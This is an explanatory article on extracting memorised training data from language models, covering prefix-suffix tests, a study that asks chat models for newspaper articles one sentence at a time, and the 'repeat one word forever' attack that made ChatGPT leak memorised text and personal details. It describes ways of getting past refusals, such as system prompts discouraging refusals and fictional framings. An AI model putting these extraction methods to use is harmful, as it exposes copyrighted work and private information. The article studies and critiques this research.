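# Decomposition prompts for extracting memorised training data from language models

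## Memorised text, direct requests and why they fail

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights until the predictions improve. Most of that writing leaves only general traces in the weights, such as grammar, common facts and habits of style, but the model memorises a small share of it nearly word for word. Authors, publishers and privacy researchers would like to know which passages it can reproduce. The simplest test is a direct request, a single prompt that asks for the text outright or gives its opening and asks for the rest, but this often fails on chat models. Decomposition prompts instead ask for a small part of the text at a time, or set a task whose results someone can use to piece the text together. Judging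 whether they recover more than a direct request also depends on how matches are counted, because a few matching words are very weak evidence that the model memorised a passage.

### How a passage gets into the weights

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words; 50 tokens come to about 37 or 38 English words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which "time" is probably the most likely token after "once upon a". The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Other rules draw at random from the more likely tokens, so the output varies.

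The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given everything before it, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the chance of producing all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens it drops to about 0.003%. Tokens in ordinary prose rarely all reach 90%, because most sentences could continue in several ways. When a model does assign a high probability to a long and distinctive passage from its training data, it has almost always memorised the passage, meaning that training has encoded that specific text in the weights.

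*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit more memorised text as they get larger, as a passage occurs more often in the training data, and as the prompt includes more of the preceding context. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab tested some of the causes directly. They continued training two copies of a partly trained model, inserting a chosen sequence into one copy's data at a fixed frequency. The model memorised the sequence only after a fair amount of repetition. Better-trained models memorised more, and shuffled tokens were harder to memorise than ordinary sentences.

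The Stanford group also found that most models with about seven billion parameters (weights) can complete the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, which ends "thank you very much". The researchers still got that ending after changing the surname from Dursley to Weasley or Slytherin and altering the address. This matters for indirect prompts because it shows that extracting a memorised passage does not always require its exact opening words.

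How much a model has memorised varies greatly from text to text, so the average is a poor guide to any one book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a corpus of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

### From the weights to the output

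Memorisation is a fact about the weights. Extraction is something a user does: prompting a model so that it outputs memorised training text verbatim or nearly so. Cooper and Grimmelmann use a wider term, regurgitation, for any output that closely copies training text, whether or not the user wanted it. Where the user wanted something else, the result is unprompted reproduction. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) deals with this everyday case, comparing answers to benign prompts with text on the web. In the most extreme cases nearly 100% of an answer matched existing pages, often as a patchwork of several. (Whether a memorised passage is a "copy" in the legal sense is a separate question, and one for courts.)

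A model can encode a passage and still almost never produce it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They also calculated that a user making up to 100,000 attempts at each passage could count on getting 12.3% of the book word for word. The rest of the memorised text was too improbable for anyone to reach by sampling.

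### The prefix-suffix test

In the standard test of extraction, a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a text in the training data and splits them into a prefix of 50 and a suffix of 50. The researcher gives the model only the prefix, and the model generates 50 tokens, usually by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the true suffix. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models* that developers use this test in their own release reports.

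A test that requires the greedy continuation to match the source exactly can miss memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, give an example using a passage about Tom and Daisy from *The Great Gatsby* and an older Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The greedy continuation matched the book except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the test recorded a failure. The model still had about a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix when sampled. Looser versions of the test accept near-verbatim matches, or measure the chance of success over repeated samples.

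Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose the 50-token threshold in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* so that two texts would not match by accident. In news articles that were certain to be newer than a large public training dataset, they found no overlap with the dataset longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded matches with little information, such as lists of numbers or repeated blank space, which can be long without being meaningful.

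A later experiment shows how short suffixes can inflate the measured extraction rate. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cut-off and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked the next 10. The model reproduced those 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which set the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction therefore reflected the model's general ability to predict English text. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

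Ten tokens are seven or eight words, and a match that short is weak evidence of memorisation. A five-word match is weaker still, since it could be a common phrase such as "at the end of the". *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that each further word multiplies the ways the sentence could have gone, so the chance of an accidental match falls steeply with length. At five words, accident remains a reasonable explanation.

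Predictable text above that length can still be mistaken for memorised text. The Stanford AI Lab researchers describe a list of medical abbreviations that occurred exactly once in the training data of a model called Pythia. The model completed the list word for word, but an earlier version, saved before training had reached the list, completed it just as well.

### What goes wrong with chat models

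The prefix-suffix test relies on the model continuing whatever text it receives. Chat software places the user's message inside a template and marks where the reply begins, so the model starts a new answer instead of continuing from the user's last word. Ahmed and colleagues call the standard test infeasible on such systems for this reason.

After the initial training on raw text, developers train a chat model to follow instructions and certain policies, a stage usually called alignment. These policies may cover requests for training data, in which case the model may refuse openly or give a vaguer reply. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginning of a passage about the BBC, stopping just before the number of staff, and asked it to repeat the text and continue. ChatGPT apologised and said that the user had not supplied complete information about the staff. The researchers later showed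 that the model had memorised the passage.

An output filter may still stop generated text from reaching the user. This is separate software that checks the text, for instance against a database of copyrighted works, and blocks it if it matches. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that such filters belong to the surrounding system and that adding one does not change the model's weights. According to Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the leading companies have told courts that they rely on alignment, output filters and system prompts (standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's message) to prevent verbatim copying.

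The combined effect of chat format and alignment can be large. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a 50-token run that also appeared in a large collection of web text. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training, the figure was at least 0.85%, about 40 times higher. Nasr and colleagues thought it more likely that alignment was hiding memorised text than that the chat model had memorised less. The comparison alone could not settle this, since OpenAI had not disclosed the size of either model, but a different kind of prompt on the same chat model did.

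Even without a chat layer, one extraction method can miss text that another recovers. In their earlier study, Nasr and colleagues compared the prefix-suffix test with random prompting on GPT-Neo, an open model with six billion parameters. Both methods recovered 1,799 of the same sequences. The prefix-suffix test alone recovered another 3,211, and random prompting alone recovered another 618, even though the prefix-suffix test had given the model the true opening of each sequence. A failed direct request is therefore no evidence that the text is absent from the weights, let alone from the training data.

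### Splitting, repeating, reassembling

Suppose a model has memorised an invented story called "The Harbour Clock", which begins, "The harbour clock stopped at noon, and nobody in Carrow wound it again until the herring came back." In a direct request, a user would ask for the story, or give half of that sentence and ask for the rest.

A user can split the request by asking for only the first sentence of "The Harbour Clock", then asking for the next sentence in the next prompt, and so on. Keeping each reply short also helps because the probability of an exact copy falls with every token, so a long passage is harder to get in one piece than in several.

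A repetition prompt might ask the model to write the word "herring" over and over, without mentioning the story. The user hopes that the model will eventually stop repeating the word and that some of what it writes next will be memorised text, but has little control over which text that will be.

To reassemble a passage, the user restates its content in another form. The user might write that a harbour clock stops at midday and stays unwound until the herring return, then ask for the full opening paragraph. This targets one passage very precisely, but the prompt already gives away much of its content.

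### Checking an output against the truth

Researchers then have to establish where the text these prompts produce came from. Ideally they have the training corpus itself, as with OLMo 2, because a match then proves that the passage was in the training data. Companies seldom publish their corpora, so Nasr and colleagues built a proxy by merging four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text and indexing it for fast search. A long match in the proxy is strong evidence that the model trained on the passage, but the proxy covers only part of the real training data, so a missing match means little and the resulting counts are lower bounds. The proxy suits repetition prompts, where nobody can predict which document the model will reproduce.

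When a text is split or reassembled, the target is known, so a single reference document is enough. Ahmed and colleagues compared their outputs with one copy of each book. They had no access to the training data, so they inferred membership from the output, reasoning that nothing else could explain such a long, close match. This makes length more important, and they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

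Matching output is not evidence of memorisation if the prompt has already supplied the answer, a problem known as prompt leakage. Cooper gives the example of a chatbot asked to repeat the first line of *Harry Potter* when the line is printed in the prompt. The chatbot will comply whether or not it has memorised the book. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran this exercise on 3,000 training sequences and 3,000 others, the model copied both sets at equal rates. Leakage can also be subtler. The prompt summarising "The Harbour Clock" contains "until the herring return". If the model responds with "until the herring came back", five words match the story exactly, but any fluent writer could have produced them by rephrasing the prompt.

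A negative control measures how often a test reports false positives. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as an experiment on text outside the training data, where any extraction registered is a false positive. In their study of books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran two. They tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the training cut-off. For one such novel, excluding the copyright notice and well-known quotations, no 50-token suffix reached a probability of a ten-trillionth of one per cent, far below the 0.1% they required for a success. They also tested books from Books3 on Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. One of these books produced a few hits, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4's training data very probably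 included those passages from other sources, so hits in a negative control also need checking.

A control for a decomposition prompt is only informative if it keeps the form of the prompt. If researchers give a model detailed summaries of an old book, they would also have to give it equally detailed summaries of a book published after the model's training ended, and count the matches in the same way.

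## Asking for news articles one sentence at a time

In 2024, researchers at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that is now part of Cisco, used a method they called decomposition to try to extract newspaper articles from two leading chat models, asking for one sentence at a time. They did not name the models, labelling them α and β. The test set held 3,723 articles from *The New York Times* and 1,349 from *The Wall Street Journal*. Model α reproduced at least one exact sentence from 73 of the Times articles and seven of the Journal articles. In six of the Times articles, it reproduced more than 20% of the sentences. As a negative control, the researchers also used articles from 2024, which neither model could have seen in training. They did not ask for the same articles outright, so the study cannot show how much splitting the request helped.

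### The procedure

The researchers already had the full text of every article. The Times articles dated from 2015 to 2023 and came from four sections of the newspaper's website, chosen at random. The Journal articles were news and opinion pieces from 2017 to 2023. For each article, the researchers generated a short summary specific enough to identify it and gave the summary to the model with a hint about the newspaper. They then asked for the title, author and date. As SecurityWeek's *AI Guardrails Under Fire* explains, the title never appeared in the user's messages. The model supplied it, and the user could then ask about "this article".

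Next, the researchers quoted a sentence from the article and asked the model for only the sentence after it. They worked through the first ten sentences this way, always quoting the newspaper's own text regardless of the model's previous answer.

In the last round, they built up a longer conversation. Before asking for the sixth sentence, for example, they inserted five earlier requests and the five true sentences, formatted as the model's own replies. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, almost to zero, making decoding nearly greedy.

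The later steps could still work when the identification step failed. One Journal piece reprinted a public letter of 19 October 2020 about Russian disinformation. The prompt's summary credited the piece to "WSJ Writers", and the model gave that as the author. It assembled a title from words in the summary and dated the piece 15 October, four days before the letter's release. Even so, Alpha's version was among the three best Journal results across both models.

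A model can learn an article's title, author and date without being trained on the article itself, because links, reading lists and other articles repeat those details all over the web. SecurityWeek therefore goes too far in treating correct details as confirmation that the article was in the training data.

### What counted as a match

The researchers scored each article by the percentage of its sentences that the model reproduced. An invented 20-word sentence can illustrate the four measures relevant here: "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old ferry terminal, which has served the island's fishing families since 1911."

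The strictest measure counts only exact matches, so the model has to return all 20 words. If it writes "Monday" instead of "Tuesday", it scores nothing for that sentence.

A near-match may differ from the original by up to 10%. If the model writes "Monday" for "Tuesday" and "shut" for "close", it changes two of the sentence's 20 words and fewer than 12 of its 120 characters, so the sentence still passes. If the model also writes "harbour" for "island's", the sentence fails. The researchers used a standard search algorithm called Bitap to find near-matches.

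The researchers counted near-matches both by position and regardless of position. If the ferry sentence is fourth in the article, the positional count includes it only if the model produces it when the user asks for the fourth sentence. The non-positional count includes it anywhere, so the model still scores if it skips ahead and returns the ninth sentence instead. For one later check, the researchers used a positional count that ignored quotations, so a sentence made up of the mayor's words would add nothing even if the model returned it perfectly.

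Six exact matches in a 25-sentence article give a score of 24%, just over the 20% threshold that the researchers used to single out their best results. The first two rounds covered only ten sentences per article, so a single match scored 10%.

Sentences as short as eight words counted. That is about 11 tokens, far below the usual 50 and short enough to match by accident. The 10% error allowance is less of a worry. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* later allowed the same proportion of errors, five tokens in 50, but in passages of about 37 words, where an accidental match is much less likely.

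The researchers disqualified any sentence that contained one of seven stock phrases from the Times or twelve from the Journal, because these would have matched too easily. Most were copyright notices and invitations to write in or subscribe to a newsletter.

### Three rounds

Round one covered every article. For each model, the researchers then kept only the articles that had produced a near-match in any position. They narrowed the set again after round two.

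| Newspaper and model | Articles in round one | Round two | Round three | At least one exact sentence in round three | Over 20% of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times, Alpha | 3,723 | 854 | 146 | 73 | 6 |
| Times, Beta | 3,723 | 100 | 32 | 11 | 2 |
| Journal, Alpha | 1,349 | 203 | 25 | 7 | not given |
| Journal, Beta | 1,349 | 26 | 10 | 1 | not given |

In round two the researchers ran each of four versions of the prompt once. Three opened with worked examples in which an assistant correctly continues short invented articles. The examples made little difference. With them, the number of Times articles from which Alpha gave exact sentences rose from 28 to between 29 and 34, and the number from which it gave near-matches fell from 109 to between 82 and 88. For Beta, the version with the longest instructions cut the number of articles with a near-match from 21 to 2.

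The wording affected which articles could be extracted. Alpha produced a near-match for 147 Times articles in this round, 34 of them only without the worked examples and 37 only with them, so nearly half the matches appeared with only one of the two prompt styles.

Refusals explain very little of the drop in numbers. Alpha refused to answer for only four of the 854 Times articles. It answered for the other 850, but most of its output did not match the articles. When the model answered, the main obstacle to extraction was that it had not memorised the text or that these prompts could not extract it.

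Round three used the longer conversations to request every sentence of the remaining articles. Alpha reproduced at least one exact sentence from 73 of the 146 Times articles, a near-match in the right position from 102, and a near-match in any position from 113. It got 3.6% of the sentences exactly right across all 146 articles, which is about 7% in the 73 articles with any exact sentence. Without the six best articles, the average for the other 67 is about 6% at most, or one or two sentences in a 30-sentence article.

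The study's evidence that large parts of an article can be recovered therefore comes from eight results, six from Alpha and two from Beta. Later accounts are less precise. In its own summary, Cisco describes the sentences from the 73 articles as "almost verbatim", although the study counted them as exact. For Beta and the Journal, Cisco lists three articles with such a sentence, which is the number with an exact sentence in round one. In round three, only one article yielded an exact sentence, while three had a near-match in the right position.

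The 73 could also be too low, because the last round used the strongest prompt only on articles that had passed the first two. With that prompt, Alpha might have reproduced a sentence from some of the 3,577 Times articles dropped from its test in those earlier rounds.

### Articles the models could not have seen

The negative control's results vary widely by model and newspaper. Alpha produced near-matches for 20% of the Times articles from before its training cut-off and for 17% of those from after it, so a near-match from Alpha on a Times article is almost worthless as evidence of memorisation. Chance accounts for about 85% of its near-matches on the earlier articles, compared with about a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions in the OLMo 2 experiment on Wikipedia.

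The same model looks much better on the Journal. Alpha gave a near-match in the right position for 13% of the older articles and for five of the 425 newer ones (1.2%). Beta gave none for the newer Journal articles. It gave near-matches for two of roughly 900 newer Times articles, one of them an exact match.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose correcting this kind of comparison by subtracting the rate on comparable text that the model has not seen from the rate on training text. For Alpha, this leaves 20 − 17 = 3 percentage points on the Times and about 12 on the Journal. Before the subtraction, Alpha seemed to have memorised more of the Times than of the Journal.

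It is unclear why the Times controls produced so many false positives for Alpha. Stock lines that recur across Times articles are a plausible cause, since the filter covered only seven phrases. But Beta had hardly any false positives on the same articles, so something about Alpha must also contribute.

This also affects the second round, because the researchers used near-matches to decide which articles went through. Many of Alpha's 854 Times articles probably reached round two by accident, which would help explain why only 109 of them produced a near-match again with the plain version of the prompt. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to random sampling, and suspected that their method could not reliably extract an article even if the model had memorised it. Random sampling surely played some part, especially since each article now had only one try per prompt.

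Exact matches separated the older and newer articles better. In round one, Alpha gave exact sentences from five of the older Journal articles and Beta from three, while neither gave any from the newer Journal articles. But Beta did give an exact match from one newer Times article, a rate of about one in 900. At that rate, about four matches would be expected in 3,723 articles, and Beta's final total for the Times was 11. This comparison is a reason for caution, but it is too rough to serve as an estimate because the rate is based on one article and the rounds used different prompts.

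The larger gap is that the controls appear only in round one. By round three the researchers had changed the prompt, lowered the temperature, extended the test to whole articles and twice kept only the articles that had done best. Each of these changes could also produce more matches on unseen articles. A proper control would have put the 2024 articles through all three rounds, with the same selection after each. Without that, nobody can tell how many of the 73 articles would have yielded an exact sentence even if the model had never seen them.

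### How much the prompt gave away

The researchers gave the model true text before every answer, much as the prefix-suffix test does. This tests memorisation fairly if the controls get the same help, but it shows less about what an ordinary user could recover.

Someone who does not have the article would have to feed the model's own replies back to it. Suppose a model gets each sentence right 20% of the time when given the true text up to that point, and that each success is independent. The chance of getting three sentences in a row right is then 0.8%. After the first mistake, the user would be asking for the sentence that follows an invented one. In the experiment, the next prompt always gave the model the correct text again.

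In an interview reported by Crouse (2025), in *Cisco Talos Researcher Reveals Method That Causes LLMs to Expose Training Data*, the Cisco researcher Amy Chang said that a model would sometimes begin with published text and then invent more. A newspaper can check such an answer against its archive, but an outsider looking for a private document has no original to compare it with. Cisco cites the extraction of private documents as a concern, but its researchers had every document in hand, so their experiment did not test the method in the outsider's situation.

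Supplying the earlier text can also give away the answer. Alpha's other Journal article among the three best results was about upcoming layoffs at Meta. A sentence near the top calls them the first broad staff cuts in the company's history, and almost the same sentence appears again a few lines later. A remark by Mark Zuckerberg about which teams would grow also appears twice. In round three, the model's context already included the first version when the researchers asked for the second. The model only needed to repeat it, and a changed word would fall within a 10% allowance.

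A model can also produce near-matches to routine reporting without having memorised the article. Beta's best Journal article was a weekly report on claims for unemployment benefit, a kind of story that tends to reuse the same sentences with new figures. A model that has learned the usual wording can write most of such a sentence, and the sentence may still pass as a near-match if a figure or two is wrong.

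Chang later told SecurityWeek that the method "can be considered a jailbreak technique". That seems more accurate than the researchers' earlier description of their prompts as non-adversarial, meaning that nothing in them was meant to trick the model. The earlier description does not fit round one, where the system prompt included instructions that discouraged refusals. The researchers did not repeat that round without those instructions. They went back to a generic system prompt in round three, so the final counts do not depend directly on the instructions, but they do depend on a conversation in which the model appears to have already complied several times.

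### Quotations and widely copied text

Some of the sentences the models reproduced were quotations. A politician's best-known line appears on thousands of web pages, so a model might produce it without having trained on the article. The researchers anticipated this objection and ran a separate test.

They gave each model a summary of an article, without the title, author or year, and asked it to write a new article on the subject in the newspaper's style. They then looked for quotations that appeared in both the real article and the new one. Alpha produced at least one such quotation for 45 of its 146 final-round Times articles and Beta for 13 of its 32, or about a third overall.

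None of the articles with a score above 20% was in that group. Many articles with a generic quotation also had matches outside quotations. The researchers concluded from this that, in the high-scoring cases, the model was drawing on the specific article rather than on general knowledge of the topic.

The test answers the objection about famous lines reasonably well. It does not address sentences that a model could infer from the preceding text, because the summary-only prompt contained none of that text. It also does not show where the model had read the words. For example, Alpha's best results from the Times include an article consisting almost entirely of Boris Johnson's statement on withdrawing from the Conservative leadership race in 2022. Reuters had already published the statement, and the Times took the text from there. A model asked for a general article on the subject may well not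 quote the statement at length, in which case the Times article would pass the quotation test even though the statement was available from other sources.

The same is true of several other well-reproduced texts. The Times article that Beta reproduced best lists 36 questions from a psychology study about intimacy between strangers. The Journal's piece on disinformation reprints an open letter by 51 former intelligence officials. Exact matches with these passages are good evidence that the model memorised the questions or the letter, but they do not show that its training data included either newspaper's copy.

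Repetition probably explains much of this. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* had already linked greater memorisation to more copies in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave Comma, an open model with known training data, the beginnings of passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. It did so in 0.9% of replies when the passage occurred once in the data and 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times, although the second figure comes from only 26 prompts.

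Alpha's main example was a popular 2021 Times essay about "languishing", the flat mood that many people felt during the pandemic. According to Crouse, the researchers chose it because it contained unusual turns of phrase. These make an accidental match less likely, which suits a demonstration, but they also make the essay a poor guide to what the method recovers from an ordinary news report. Cisco concedes that the results are "not conclusive in proving what these models were trained on".

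### The missing direct request

The researchers say chatbots refuse to reproduce an article when a user asks for it outright. Cisco shows one such refusal. SecurityWeek reports another, in which the user loosely described an article without naming it. The chatbot declined to print the text but gave the title, author and date. Crouse says both models refused at first. None of these sources gives a refusal rate.

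The study includes no test in which the researchers asked Alpha and Beta directly for all of the articles and scored the answers in the same way. Its main results compare versions of the sentence-by-sentence prompt with one another, and the appendices contain prompts, stock phrases and examples of recovered articles.

That comparison would have needed care, because the first-round prompts differed from a plain direct request in two ways. They asked for less text at a time, and they came with a system prompt that discouraged refusals. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have made both kinds of request with and without the system prompt. If the direct request had worked as well as the split one with the system prompt in place, splitting would have added nothing.

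In an independent study, *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) asked several models for whole Times articles by title. This comes close to a direct-request arm, but their prompt used a fictional scenario to get around refusals. They tested 100 arbitrary articles from before the end of 2022, 90 published after the models were trained, and 99 that the Times had cited in its lawsuit against OpenAI. For each answer, they measured the longest unbroken run of characters that matched the article.

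For GPT-4, the average was 33 characters on the arbitrary articles and 29 on the unseen ones, or about six words in both cases. The articles from the lawsuit averaged 65 characters, even though the researchers had to exclude more than half of GPT-4's answers for those articles because of filters and refusals. When they also supplied the opening of each article, the three averages were 31, 27 and 70.

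The figures do not show that asking for one sentence at a time recovers more from ordinary articles than asking for the whole article. Alpha gave an exact sentence from about 2% of the Times articles, and on these figures whole-article requests could have worked just as often. If GPT-4 had reproduced a 120-character sentence from two of the 100 arbitrary articles and about 30 characters from each of the rest, those two sentences would have raised its average by less than two characters. The measured gap between arbitrary and unseen articles was four characters.

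The two studies also used different articles and may have used different models, but both found that most news articles could not be extracted. Freeman and colleagues found much more memorised text in the lawsuit articles, which they describe as highly duplicated. Robust Intelligence's best results included several texts that other outlets had also published.

### Why splitting might work

The researchers suggested an explanation based on compositional reasoning, the ability to understand a whole from its parts. In their account, a chat model refuses a request for a complete article but handles each request for a single sentence separately, without inferring that 30 such requests add up to the article.

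They acknowledged that this was a hypothesis and left the experiments for later. It fits their last round rather badly, because by then the conversation contained the earlier requests and all the earlier sentences, so the model did not have to infer the user's aim from a single question. Other explanations are possible, and none of the study's experiments can distinguish between them.

Later researchers tested piecemeal extraction mainly on books. Ahmed and colleagues had production models continue a book in short instalments. In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) asked for individual scenes. They also compared their method with a simpler prompt that gives the beginning of a passage, and ran the full method on books published after the models' training. The newspaper study had neither of these checks. Neither group repeated the experiment with newspaper articles, and outsiders could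 not repeat it exactly because only the original researchers and the companies they notified know which models Alpha and Beta were.

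## Asking a model to repeat one word

In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, wrote it several hundred times and then produced unrelated text, some of which matched its training data word for word. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. A repetition prompt requires no text from the target, whereas the researchers who tested newspaper articles needed the full text of each article before they could ask for its sentences. However, the user cannot choose which passage a repetition prompt recovers. OpenAI has since blocked prompts of this kind, and these prompts recovered almost nothing from most other models.

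### What ChatGPT produced

The prompt told the model to repeat a word forever and supplied some copies of the word to start with. The researchers use the term "divergence" for the moment when a model that has been repeating the word correctly starts writing something else. Most of what ChatGPT wrote after that was nonsense.

Memorised text made up about 3% of the tokens, roughly 150 times the 0.02% obtained by prompting the same model with random Wikipedia snippets. This was also three times the rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the related model without conversational training. The chat model had therefore memorised plenty of text that its alignment and chat format had kept out of its output.

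The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred others exceeded 1,000. The model also produced the whole of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a paper in *Nature* and an exact bitcoin address. Some of the web addresses it printed contained long random strings that no model could plausibly produce by chance. In a few places it joined two memorised texts, such as two standard software licences. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* traced some of the published passages to CNN, Goodreads and personal blogs.

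The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for names, birthdays, phone numbers, and email and street addresses, then searched for these details in a large collection of web text to make sure the model hadn't invented them. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such information, 85.8% contained genuine details. One output included a person's email signature with their contact information. In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, Nasr and colleagues report a lower figure of 9.5%, but they counted only phone numbers and email addresses, using automatic tools.

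Repeating "company" produced over 164 times as much memorised text as repeating "know". Some words made the model drift less often, and some led to less memorised text when it did drift. The word could also slightly influence the subject of the output, since prompts containing "book" or "poem" yielded passages from novels and whole poems.

In these tests, only words that form a single token worked, although other researchers later found exceptions. The researchers could examine this more closely in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI published that model's token probabilities. After 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions.

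### Checking the output without OpenAI's data

A repetition prompt contains almost nothing except one word, so prompt leakage cannot explain a long match. But the source could be any web page, so the researchers compared the output with their nine-terabyte proxy corpus, built from The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma with duplicate documents removed.

They indexed this corpus with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "herring", the list would be "erring", "g", "herring", "ing", "ng", "ring", "rring". To find out whether "rin" occurs in the word, a program looks at the middle entry, "ing". Since "rin" comes later in the alphabet, the program discards the first half and looks at the middle of what remains, "ring", which begins with "rin". Each step halves the list, so searching nine trillion entries would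 take about 43 steps. The full index was 45 terabytes, too large for one computer's memory, so the researchers split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. The computation took three weeks on one large machine.

They then searched the index for the model's output, again counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. If a model reproduces 90 tokens of a web page but gets the 46th wrong, the longest exact run is 45 tokens and the passage does not count. To see how much this strict test missed, including text from pages outside the corpus, the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in the corpus.

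The manual check found 80 extra matches partly because it searched more widely and partly because it accepted text that was nearly the same as a web page, while the automatic check required an exact copy. Google also indexes pages written after the model was trained, which cannot be the source of the model's output.

Another estimate suggested a much smaller shortfall. Using a random 200 gigabytes of the corpus, the researchers still found just under 20% of the memorised text they had found with all nine terabytes. From the way the total grew with the size of the corpus, they predicted that doubling it would add about another 20%. That prediction assumes that the new text would resemble the old, and the source matters. They found less memorised text with RefinedWeb, which is about a terabyte, than with The Pile, which is under half that size.

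Someone without a corpus to check against would have to guess which outputs were memorised. The researchers tried an automatic score that combines how predictable a text is to the model with how well it compresses. Manual searches confirmed only about 30% of the outputs it selected, although the researchers describe the score as highly accurate. A user who wanted private information would therefore get far more invented or untraceable text than memorised text, and would have no dependable way to tell them apart.

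### Estimating the total

The peer-reviewed version reports 27,171 recovered passages for the same $200, or less than a cent each. Over 93% of them appeared only once in all the output, which suggests that many more could be extracted.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They might mark 100 fish, return them, and later catch 50, of which ten have marks. Marked fish therefore probably make up a fifth of the lake's fish, which puts the total at about 500. This method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised passages far more readily than others. The easy ones keep turning up, so the method underestimates the total.

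Nasr and colleagues instead used Good–Turing estimation, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 80 of 100 memorised outputs were passages that had appeared only once, the next memorised output would have about an 80% chance of being new. They repeated this calculation for many hypothetical future outputs and estimated a minimum of 1.5 million distinct memorised 50-token sequences.

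The researchers advise against relying on this number. On the open model GPT-Neo, the method needed 500 million extracted examples to give a stable answer, over 1,000 times as many as they had from ChatGPT. They instead assumed that ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo's, which gives hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. (The sequences must overlap heavily, since even 100 million separate ones would fill some 20 gigabytes.) This is a large assumption, because GPT-Neo is a much older model without chat training. The passages matched in the corpus are far better evidence than either projection.

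### Asking for the same passages directly

A newspaper checking whether ChatGPT memorised a particular article could run repetition prompts for months without seeing it. With a direct request, the newspaper can at least specify the article. Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods using text they already knew the model had memorised.

The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced after it stopped repeating the word. They gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens and had it continue. ChatGPT completed the passage exactly in 3.5% of cases and came within five tokens in another 4%. It failed in the other 92.5%, although it had produced all of the passages earlier.

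They then gave the same beginnings to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It completed 75% of the passages exactly and came within five words on 84%. The two models had evidently memorised much of the same text in their initial training, and the later chat training had not removed it. A developer who ran only the standard test on the chat model would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

This is good evidence that an indirect prompt can recover text that a direct request misses, which the newspaper study could not show for its own prompts. But the comparison favours repetition, because the researchers chose the passages from its successes. Had they started with 1,000 memorised passages chosen in some other way, repetition would probably have recovered very few of them, given that most passages it did produce came up only once. (The same group later recovered chosen passages by fine-tuning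 the model, or training it further on selected examples.)

### Why a long run of one word confuses a model

Nasr and colleagues offered an early guess at the cause. During training, developers join many documents together with a special marker between them, and the model learns that text before the marker is unrelated to text after it. The researchers suspected that a long run of one word has a similar effect, making the model behave as if a new document were starting. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, they found that some of the internal values for the repeated word became very similar to those for the marker that opens a text.

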